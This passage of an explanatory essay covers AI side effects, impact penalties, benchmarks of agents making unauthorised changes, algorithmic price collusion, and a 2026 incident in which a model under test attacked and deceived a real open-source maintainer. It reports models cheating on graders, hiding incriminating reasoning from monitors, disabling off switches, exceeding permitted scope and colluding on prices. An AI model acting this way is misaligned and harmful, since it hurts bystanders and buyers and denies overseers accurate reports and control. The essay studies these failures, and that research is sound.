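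Such a wide gap suggests that frequent cheating isn't an inevitable result of training capable models. But the tracker had only just launched, so it can compare companies but not show a decline over time. The evidence on whether misbehaviour has declined comes partly from the developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic work settings. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* replies that the largest improvements came in areas related to the Hugging Face incident, and that the two models misbehaved about equally in more realistic environments.

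Any such rate also depends on what testers notice. If a model and its successor both cheat on 10% of tasks, but testers catch 90% of the first model's cheating and only 10% of the second's, the observed rate falls from 9% to 1%. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* raises this worry about Astra, which can keep incriminating steps out of its written reasoning and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

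Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models that it tested for hacking skills in 2026, but it doesn't treat this as proof that the models intended to deceive. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and researchers also missed some cases when they read the models' written reasoning. These were older models on a different test, so their rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's.

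Low rates still make a model safer to use, because it leaves other people's files alone, whatever its reasons. But a reward-seeking model that expects a grader to catch it will also leave the files alone. To find out whether a model is reward-seeking, testers have to change what it believes about the grader, and even that can fail. When Højmark and colleagues' examples showed GPT-5.5 the grader's preference directly, it treated the conflict with users' preferences as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

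## Side effects and penalties for causing them

A system that has learned the goal it was given and doesn't cheat can still do damage, because the goal may give it no reason to leave other things alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, since going round takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall. Impact penalties are meant to discourage side effects in general, so that the designer doesn't have to list them.

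### What counts as a side effect

A *side effect* is a change the system causes that its objective neither requires nor counts, such as a vase broken by a robot carrying a box. Broken eggs are not a side effect of making an omelette, because they are a means to the goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses these examples to explain that a penalty should make the robot walk round the vase but still let it break the eggs. One way to tell a side effect from a means is to imagine that the change reversed itself at once. The box would still arrive if the vase reassembled itself, but there would be no omelette if the eggs did.

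Amodei and colleagues use *accident* to mean any harmful, unexpected result of a system whose designer intended something else. The broken vase is an accident if the designer never thought of it, and so is a box that the robot drops because it was poorly trained. A side effect is not an accident if it is expected, as when a delivery firm knows that its vans wake people up. If someone orders the robot to smash the vase, the damage is the goal, so it is neither an accident nor a side effect.

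### Why side effects tend to be bad

Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. For example, most random changes to a tidy room make it worse.

Side effects follow from the task rather than occurring at random, and some are welcome, as when a robot opens a window to throw out rubbish and airs the room. The present state of the world also includes things nobody chose, such as damp walls and polluted rivers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" accepts that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, and describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others. Side effects may still disturb surroundings that people have arranged to suit themselves. That is a reason for caution when a designer knows little about a change, but it doesn't show that any particular change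 is bad.

### The three parts of a penalty

Krakovna and colleagues write the reward at each step as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

where *r* is the reward for the task. The *baseline* s′ is the state to compare with, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the penalty's weight. As with any weighted penalty, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it, which is how the robot gets to break the eggs.

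The simplest measure of side effects counts how many things have changed, but the result depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description includes the position of its blades, but as no change if it includes only whether the fan is on.

Another measure asks whether the system could still get back to the baseline. This catches irreversible damage, but it gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead counts how many states the system can no longer reach:

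$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of all states, and R(s; x) is how easily the system can get from *s* to *x*. R is γ<sup>N</sup> if *x* is *N* steps away and 0 if the system can never get there. With γ = 1, distance doesn't matter, so in a predictable world R is 1 if the system can reach *x* and 0 if it can't.

### A vase on six squares

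Suppose the robot moves one square at a time on this floor and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

There are 11 states: five with the vase intact and the robot on one of the other squares, and six with the vase broken and the robot on any square. The robot can reach all 11 from the start, but only six once it breaks the vase. With γ = 1, the relative reachability penalty is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, for breaking the vase and 0 for walking round it.

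The direct route takes two moves and the detour takes four. If each move loses the robot one point and the vase penalty applies once, the direct route loses 2 + 0.45β points and the detour loses 4. The robot takes the detour if β is above about 4.4.

Relative reachability is still not very sensitive to the amount of damage. Suppose a room contains a hundred vases and the state records only which ones are intact. Breaking one vase makes half of the possible states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking all hundred leaves only one state reachable, so the penalty is almost 1, just under twice the penalty for breaking one. If the robot has already broken three vases, breaking a fourth adds only 1/16 to the penalty.

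### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure a different kind of loss. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an action for changing how well the system could pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

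The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) is the total reward the system could earn on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as it could. Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 4, 6 and 10 if the system does nothing. An action that lowers the second to 3 and leaves the others unchanged has a penalty of (3/20)λ, or 0.15λ.

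An action that *raises* the second to 9 has the same penalty. The penalty covers gains because a system that is about to be shut down could greatly increase what it can achieve by disabling its off switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. However, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, penalising gains also discourages useful improvements.

The auxiliary goals can be random, because a side effect such as breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer should have specified. Five random goals were enough in the small grids that Turner and colleagues used. The penalty's weight, λ, mattered more. Finishing the task ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, which made the penalty exactly λ. Finishing earned a reward of 1, so a system with λ above 1 never finished.

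### What to compare with

The starting state is the obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a miniature sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer and the robot only has to walk to a goal square. Whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility, the robot took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. A robot without any penalty mostly left the dish alone.

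Comparing with a world in which the robot never acted solves this, because the customer eats the sushi there too. But in another test, the robot earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. With most versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

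The third baseline is the robot doing nothing from now on. The penalty at each step depends on how the result of the robot's latest action differs from the result of standing still. Once the vase is off the belt, standing still leaves it off, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to put it back.

Delayed harm is a problem for this baseline. A vase is still intact just after someone drops it from a tall building, and by the time it lands, doing nothing wouldn't save it. The penalty therefore has to compare predictions of what will happen later. In a test by Turner and colleagues, a system would shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off switch. Disabling the switch looked like a tiny change compared with waiting one step, because after waiting, the system could still disable it on the next step. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the unscaled penalty was 1, whereas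 comparing with actual shutdown would have made it 250. The system disabled the switch when the penalty compared only one step, but not when it was based on predictions further ahead.

Penalising a robot for the side effects its actions are predicted to cause may not make it prevent them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, because each action is compared with doing nothing, and doing nothing at that point would lead to a broken vase.

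| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the customer's food | Keeps the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Doing nothing from the start | Leaves the food alone | Puts the vase back to break | Closes the door |
| Doing nothing from now on | Leaves the food alone | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an effect of the robot's own actions. They differ only in that saving the vase was the purpose of the task and opening the door was not, and no baseline contains that information. Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoids the failure on the belt, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty. But it does not penalise any reversible damage, and an agent using it with the same baseline disabled an off switch in another test.

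Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a car on a winding road would crash as soon as the system stopped steering, the baseline already includes the damage from the crash, so the system gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Rewarding readiness for the next task

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want to use the same place for something else afterwards. The system imagines receiving a second, unknown task in the world it leaves behind, and earns extra reward for being able to do it:

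$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

F(i) is the probability of future task *i*, and N<sub>i</sub>(s) is the number of steps needed to complete that task from state *s*. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. In the experiments, each possible future task was to reach one particular state, and all the tasks were equally likely.

This reward alone would encourage the robot to take the sushi, since some future tasks involve it. The paper therefore adds an imaginary counterpart that has done nothing since the start, and replaces N<sub>i</sub> with the larger of the two step counts. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a task would take the robot 10 steps and its counterpart 4. The task contributes 0.99<sup>10</sup>, about 0.90, and would contribute the same if the robot needed 4 steps and the counterpart 10. The robot therefore gains nothing by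 keeping open an option that would have disappeared anyway. In a predictable world, this provably removes any incentive to interfere.

The table gives the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode. In the box world, which comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the quickest route pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the coin worlds, boxes stand between the robot and the coins.

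| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no counterpart | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with counterpart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return to the start fails in the coin worlds because collecting a coin is irreversible. The robot loses that reward however it moves the boxes, so it has no reason to be careful with them. The exact calculation for future tasks works in every world where the researchers could run it, but it ran out of memory with three coins. The neural network's estimates prevented only about two thirds of the side effects in the three-coin worlds. The coin worlds also don't include a vase on a belt, where the same baseline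 led to offsetting in the earlier experiments.

### Learning the true goal later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a similar rule from uncertainty about the goal. A system acts without knowing its true goal until a person reveals it. If this happens with probability *p* at each step, the best behaviour until then maximises

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\mathbb E_R\big[R(s)\big]+p\,\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

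with a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ. Both averages run over the goals that the designer might turn out to have, and V\*<sub>R</sub>(s) is the most the system could earn from state *s* if R were the true goal. The first term rewards doing well now by the average of these goals, and the second rewards being able to pursue whichever one is right. If people expect to correct the system after about ten steps, *p* is 0.1. In this model, a system that expects correction keeps its options open because that is the best way to serve the true goal.

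The proof assumes that the correction arrives whatever the system does. The paper warns that a real system that benefits from having more options might gain by preventing people from correcting it. The paper also does not derive attainable utility preservation or any other existing penalty from the model.

A test of whether the penalty helps by this standard used 1,000 random goals, revealed at step ten. In the box world, the system with the attainable utility penalty scored higher than an ordinary one on 78% of the goals. In a world where it had to avoid bumping into a person, it scored higher on only 49%. The penalty helped greatly in both worlds when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect. When the true goal was the exact opposite, the penalised system scored only slightly lower than the ordinary one.

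### Results in SafeLife

These grids have at most a few dozen squares. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The paper concluded that existing penalties needed more work before they could handle large, changing worlds.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with just one auxiliary goal. A small neural network compressed observations from random exploration into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The system earned task reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. Side effects were disturbances to green patterns, which were not specified in either the task reward or the penalty.

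| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder penalty that counted changed cells reduced side effects more in two of the tasks where nothing else was changing. When new cells appeared at random, the penalty usually left the system wandering without earning any reward.

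The higher task rewards are surprising, since a penalty should lower them. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have acted like reward shaping and made the task easier to learn. They evaluated the systems on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew. When the penalty's weight was too high, the system stopped moving.

### Side effects of language-model agents

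An AI agent with access to someone's files or email can cause many more kinds of side effect than a robot on a grid. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 150 harmless-looking tasks and checked separately for success and for one particular harm. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest completion rate, at 98.7%, but completed only 26.7% without causing the harm.

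In one task, the user wanted a script that added the contents of one file to another, without adding them twice if someone ran it again. The agent's script emptied the first file after copying it. That prevented a second copy but was unnecessary, since the script could have checked whether the second file already contained the lines. A useful penalty therefore has to discourage changes that help achieve the goal but are avoidable, as well as changes that contribute nothing to it.

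The 37% figure is weak evidence about ordinary work, because the researchers had another model reword each task up to five times, until an agent succeeded and caused harm in the process, and then kept the best examples. People reviewed 25 of the final tasks and judged 84% to be valid tests.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. The agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful ones. Many involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The tasks also contain deliberate traps, so these rates are more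 useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they cause harm in everyday use.

Coding agents do similar things in other tests. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four agents received the same request to tidy up, and three destroyed an old settings file that the request didn't cover.

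Telling agents to ask for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% in the three models that *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested this way, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points. It isn't always clear which changes need permission. Human reviewers agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the 78 changes where they reached a clear majority, but they reached no clear majority on some others.

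### A penalty is also a proxy

The main objection to impact penalties is that designers still need to know what people value, which the penalties were meant to avoid. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, so crushing a dead leaf can be penalised as much as breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from human feedback, but this again requires information about what people value. Similarly, the delayed-specification model needs a probability for each possible goal, which Turner and colleagues admit is hard to specify. They call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to a language-model agent playing a text adventure, replacing the random goals with five smaller models that judged values such as honesty and fairness.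 Ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, with about the same game reward.

A search can exploit a penalty as it can any other proxy, as offsetting shows. Amodei and colleagues also point out that if the robot is penalised for having too much influence over its surroundings, it might destroy the vase to remove its own option of breaking it later.

Penalties can still be useful despite this objection, because they can work with much less information than a full account of human values. The single auxiliary goal in SafeLife contained no information about which patterns people wanted to keep, yet it reduced damage to those patterns in all four tasks. Designers can also start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the system begins to do useful work, as Turner and colleagues suggest, so they don't have to decide in advance how heavily to penalise each kind of harm. But someone still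 has to check whether the penalty creates new problems, because the robot in the sushi restaurant behaved better without one.

A more basic limitation is that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the *system* can still do. After the delivery van has woken 200 households, it can drive every route as well as before, so a penalty on its lost options would be close to zero. To make the penalty reflect the residents' lost sleep, the designer has to decide whose losses count.

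## Harm to people outside the system's goal

When a delivery van keeps residents awake, their lost sleep is an *externality*, an effect on people who didn't agree to it and aren't compensated for it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the examples of AI systems that intrude on privacy, discriminate against job applicants or lower wages by replacing workers. Externalities can also be good, as when a research tool leads to discoveries worth far more to society than to its developer.

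An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the operator, while a side effect is any effect the planner's goal leaves out, including effects on the operator. Wear on the firm's own tyres is a side effect if the goal leaves it out, but it isn't an externality, because the firm pays for the tyres. If the goal includes disturbance to households and the planner still disturbs five of them, their lost sleep is an externality but not a side effect.

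### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

Korinek and Balwit call a system *directly aligned* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator. They call it *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone the system affects.

The van planner that minimises driving time chooses route D, which passes 200 households. If the firm would rather spare them, route D goes against the firm's wishes as well as harming the residents. If the firm cares only about speed, the planner is directly aligned, but the residents still can't sleep, and making the planner follow the firm's wishes more faithfully won't help them.

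A socially aligned system can still cause externalities. Under the better of the van's two goals, the planner still disturbs five households to save six minutes. There is more than one reasonable way to balance such gains and losses, so someone has to choose. Maximising total welfare might mean waking the same five households every night. A rule that protects whoever is worst off would share the noise out, even if it woke more people in total.

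Voting doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose three districts rank the routes A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so every route loses to another. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that this kind of problem affects every general method of combining people's rankings, apart from letting one person decide everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker working definition, under which a system is socially aligned if it never goes against a ranking that society broadly agrees on. It sets no requirement where people disagree.

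Society also accepts some very large externalities. For example, a company that improves its product takes customers from its rivals, and Korinek and Balwit point out that social norms allow this as long as competition benefits consumers. Pricing algorithms are a difficult case because society normally accepts their goal, profit, in a seller. They become a problem if they pursue it by ceasing to compete.

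### Two sellers that stop undercutting each other

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers of similar products. Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. In every period, each program saw the two prices from the previous period, chose one of 15 prices and received its own profit as the reward. It then updated its estimate for the price it had chosen:

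$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\Big(\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\Big)$$

Here *s* is the previous pair of prices, *p* is the seller's chosen price, π is its profit and *s′* is the new pair of prices. The learning rate α controls how fast new evidence replaces old, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs first chose prices at random, then relied more and more on their estimates. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

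The researchers measured the outcome by where profits fell between two benchmarks:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

π<sup>N</sup> is the profit under ordinary competition, where neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. π<sup>M</sup> is what each seller would earn if a monopolist set both prices. Δ was between 70% and 90% for a wide range of learning settings, and 85% in the main example. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

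The study's demand formula can be used to calculate how this affects buyers. The table assumes that both sellers charge the same steady price and that each unit costs 1 to make. Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

| Situation | Price | Profit of both sellers | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 0.446 | 0.715 |
| Learned prices (Δ = 85%) | 1.77 | 0.641 | 0.452 |
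| Monopoly | 1.92 | 0.675 | 0.327 |

Prices are 20% above the competitive level and profits are 44% higher. Buyers lose 0.263, more than the 0.195 that sellers gain, because some people go without a product they would have bought at the competitive price.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both then returned to the high price over several periods. The retaliation made undercutting unprofitable, so the programs had learned a strategy that economists would recognise as collusion. This outcome served the sellers, because profit was their true objective and not a proxy for something else, but neither program's reward included the buyers' losses.

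### The same goal with a different learning rule

The way the programs learn also affects the prices they reach. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares two types of program that both have profit as their goal. One type updated only its estimate for the price it had charged, as Calvano's did. The other also worked out what it would have earned at every other price and updated all its estimates. When the programs gave no weight to future profits, the second type reached competitive prices, while the first could reach prices close to the monopoly level.

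For example, suppose two shops sell an identical item that costs them £2. One customer comes each day, will pay up to £10, and picks the cheaper shop or tosses a coin if the prices match. Both shops charge £10, so each earns an average of £4 a day. Either could earn £7 a day by charging £9 while the other stayed at £10. But one shop's program last tried £9 when its rival was charging £5, and the shop sold nothing. The program's estimate of the profit at £9 is therefore close to zero, so it keeps the price at £10.

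A program with the second rule calculates that £9 would have earned £7 today, and cuts its price to £9. The rival makes the same calculation and goes down to £8. This continues until the price reaches about £3 or £4, where undercutting no longer increases profit.

High prices can therefore arise in two ways. Calvano's programs gave weight to future profits and learned to punish price cuts. In the experiment where future profits had no weight, the threat of punishment couldn't have deterred price cuts, so prices were high because the programs failed to find a profitable cut. A better search would help buyers in the second case, even though the programs would still give no weight to buyers' interests.

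This might not be easy to use as a remedy. A program needs a good model of demand and of its rivals' prices to calculate what another price would have earned. A seller also has little reason to choose the learning rule that buyers would prefer if it can see that another rule makes more money.

### Would it happen in a real market?

The most obvious objection is that Calvano's programs take too long to settle. In the main example, they needed about 850,000 periods on average. A shop that changed its prices every hour would take 97 years, and one that changed them every minute would take about 590 days. Over that time, demand would change and new competitors would enter the market.

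Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could do most of the training in a simulation. However, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* that programs that had learned to collude with one partner stopped colluding when they were paired with a different one, and prices returned to the competitive level. The programs had adapted too closely to their training partners. Collusion survived the change only when the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn.

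The objection about time is weaker for language models because they have already learned a lot about markets in training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in a market much like Calvano's. Within 300 periods, pairs of these agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the exact prices are a poor guide to what current models would charge, but the experiment shows that collusive pricing doesn't need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice.

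Some evidence also comes from real sellers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern is consistent with weaker competition, but the researchers couldn't see the algorithms, so the result doesn't establish that the software had learned to punish price cuts.

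### Rewarding a system for other people's prospects

The most direct remedy is to put other people into the objective. Impact penalties mostly protect what the system itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward a system for how well *others* can do after it has finished. In simplified form, the reward for the system's last step is

$$\alpha_1\, r + \alpha_2\,\gamma \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(s_T)\big]$$

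where *r* is the reward for the system's own task, *s*<sub>T</sub> is the state it leaves behind, and V<sub>i</sub> is the total future reward that person *i* could expect from that state. The system doesn't know exactly what others want, so it averages over several possibilities. The weights *w*<sub>i</sub> say how much each person matters. With α₂ at zero the system is entirely selfish, and raising α₂ makes it more considerate. In small grid worlds, this led systems to avoid leaving things in a state that would get in the way of whoever came next.

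The choice of whose interests to count and how to weight them can reverse the effect. If each pricing program in Calvano's market counted its rival's profit equally with its own, both would aim for the highest joint profit and charge 1.92, the monopoly price. This would benefit the two firms at the buyers' expense. If both programs also counted the buyers' surplus equally, they would charge 1.00, the cost of making the product. Buyers' surplus would rise to 1.18 and profits would fall to zero, so no firm with fixed costs such as rent would adopt the program voluntarily.

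A person's choices don't determine whether their V should run from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100, but the second scale gives them ten times the influence. A designer who sets every *w*<sub>i</sub> to 1 has therefore not necessarily treated people equally. A reward based on the final state can also miss temporary harm. It can register a broken bicycle, since its owner can't ride it tomorrow, but it could easily miss a night of lost sleep if the residents are as well off as before by the following evening.

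### Knowing about harm without counting it

An incident in July 2026 suggests that even a very capable system may need such a term, because it may not recognise when it is about to hurt someone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unconnected with the test, and deceived the project's maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

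Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that the public versions of such models have. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but the model sometimes went beyond the limits even with correct instructions. AISI explains that the model acted to complete its task and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

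Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the case in a simulation. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was outside the permitted scope, but it attacked just as often. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay.

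The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. That is still too many, but the explicit prohibition stopped the model most of the time, whereas facts about the victim had no measurable effect on what it did.

The simplest explanation is that the model knew about the harm and gave it too little weight. But while working on the task, Mythos 5 often wrote, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad arguments always supported carrying on. So the model may not have applied, while acting, the judgement it gave when asked, but in either case its ability to recognise the harm didn't protect the maintainer.

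In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake, so its figure is also hard to interpret. All these tests involved hacking tasks, and models may behave differently in other work.

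AISI operated the system and didn't want any of this, so the incident was a failure of direct as well as social alignment. AISI therefore had a reason to stop the tests and fix the problem, which the owner of a profitable pricing program does not have.

### Changing the objective or changing the law

When an operator is content with the harm its system does, other people need a way to give it a reason to reduce that harm. Suppose a minute of driving costs the delivery firm £1, and the city charges it 10p for each household a van disturbs. A planner that minimises the firm's total costs will now choose route B, as it would with the better goal. The charge makes disturbing residents part of the firm's costs, so the planner takes it into account even if the firm doesn't care about the residents. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxes for activities that are useful but excessive, and bans for those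 whose harm outweighs their benefits. They say the revenue from a tax can go to the people who bear the harm.

Liability can have the same effect, but only if the victims claim. Suppose each disturbed household is entitled to 10p and one in ten collects it. Route D then costs the firm £30 on average, compared with £34.05 for route B, so the planner chooses D again and disturbs 200 households. Raising the damages to £1 would correct this, provided the claim rate stayed the same.

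Bystanders have particular trouble claiming compensation. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention an airline that a tribunal held liable for its chatbot's mistaken advice to a passenger. The passenger had dealt with the airline directly and knew whom to blame. A person whose booking is cancelled by someone else's AI agent may not know what happened. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents for signs of how people could hold them to account. They found clear signs of records of what the agent did in 37, of a way to repair damage in 2, and of a way for anyone to challenge an action in just 1. Companies may have procedures that they don't publish, but these are not much use to bystanders who don't know about them.

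The harm caused by pricing algorithms may not be illegal. Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly targets agreements between competitors. Calvano's programs made no agreement and only responded to prices they could see, so a court would find no secret meeting or exchange of messages.

Laws may also rely on limits that technology removes. Korinek and Balwit give the example of surveillance. Governments once had to pay people to follow a suspect, so they watched only a few people, and a legal limit on mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI made it cheap to watch everyone, so the lack of a legal limit began to matter. Similarly, the van's bad goal did no harm until the firm bought a better map.

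Korinek and Balwit therefore want some rules to apply to AI systems themselves as well as to their operators. Rules on operators are not enough, because operators don't always obey them and systems don't always do what their operators want. Systems can also be easier to inspect than people. Proving that a loan officer is biased is hard, but an auditor can test a lending algorithm on thousands of matched applications. Similarly, a regulator could run copies of a pricing program against each other and see where the price settles. That test would catch some collusion, though Eschenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome could depend on which opponent the regulator picks.

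Legal scholars disagree about how much new law this requires. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual ways of controlling someone who acts on another's behalf may fail with AI agents. Incentives, monitoring and penalties were designed for people, while AI agents act at great speed and scale and make decisions that nobody can fully interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including clearer liability. Desai and Riedl think software engineering already addresses many of these worries. An AI agent usually acts through other companies' interfaces, and those companies decide which requests to accept. A pizza chain's ordering system, for example, can refuse an agent's order for a thousand pizzas. Desai and Riedl also propose training AI agents in values, including the duty of loyalty that human agents owe to the people they represent.

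Their approach is promising for the people at either end of a transaction but offers less to anyone else. The pizza chain can protect itself through the interface it controls, but residents have no interface to protect them from a van outside their bedrooms. Loyalty could even make matters worse for residents, since a planner perfectly loyal to a firm that cares only about speed would choose route D. Engineers can make an agent respect a limit once somebody has set it, but bystanders will usually need the law to set one for them.

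## Why engagement-driven feeds recommend unwanted content

A social media feed can harm its users as well as bystanders. Most users pay nothing, and the operator earns money by selling their attention to advertisers. The *recommender system*, the software that chooses what each person sees next, therefore usually optimises for *engagement*, meaning actions the platform can count, such as clicking, commenting or continuing to watch. People sometimes engage with things they would rather not have seen.

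### How a feed chooses a post

Large feeds generally work in four steps:

1. *Candidate generation* picks a manageable number of posts from everything available. YouTube has billions of videos, far too many to compare in detail each time someone opens the site.
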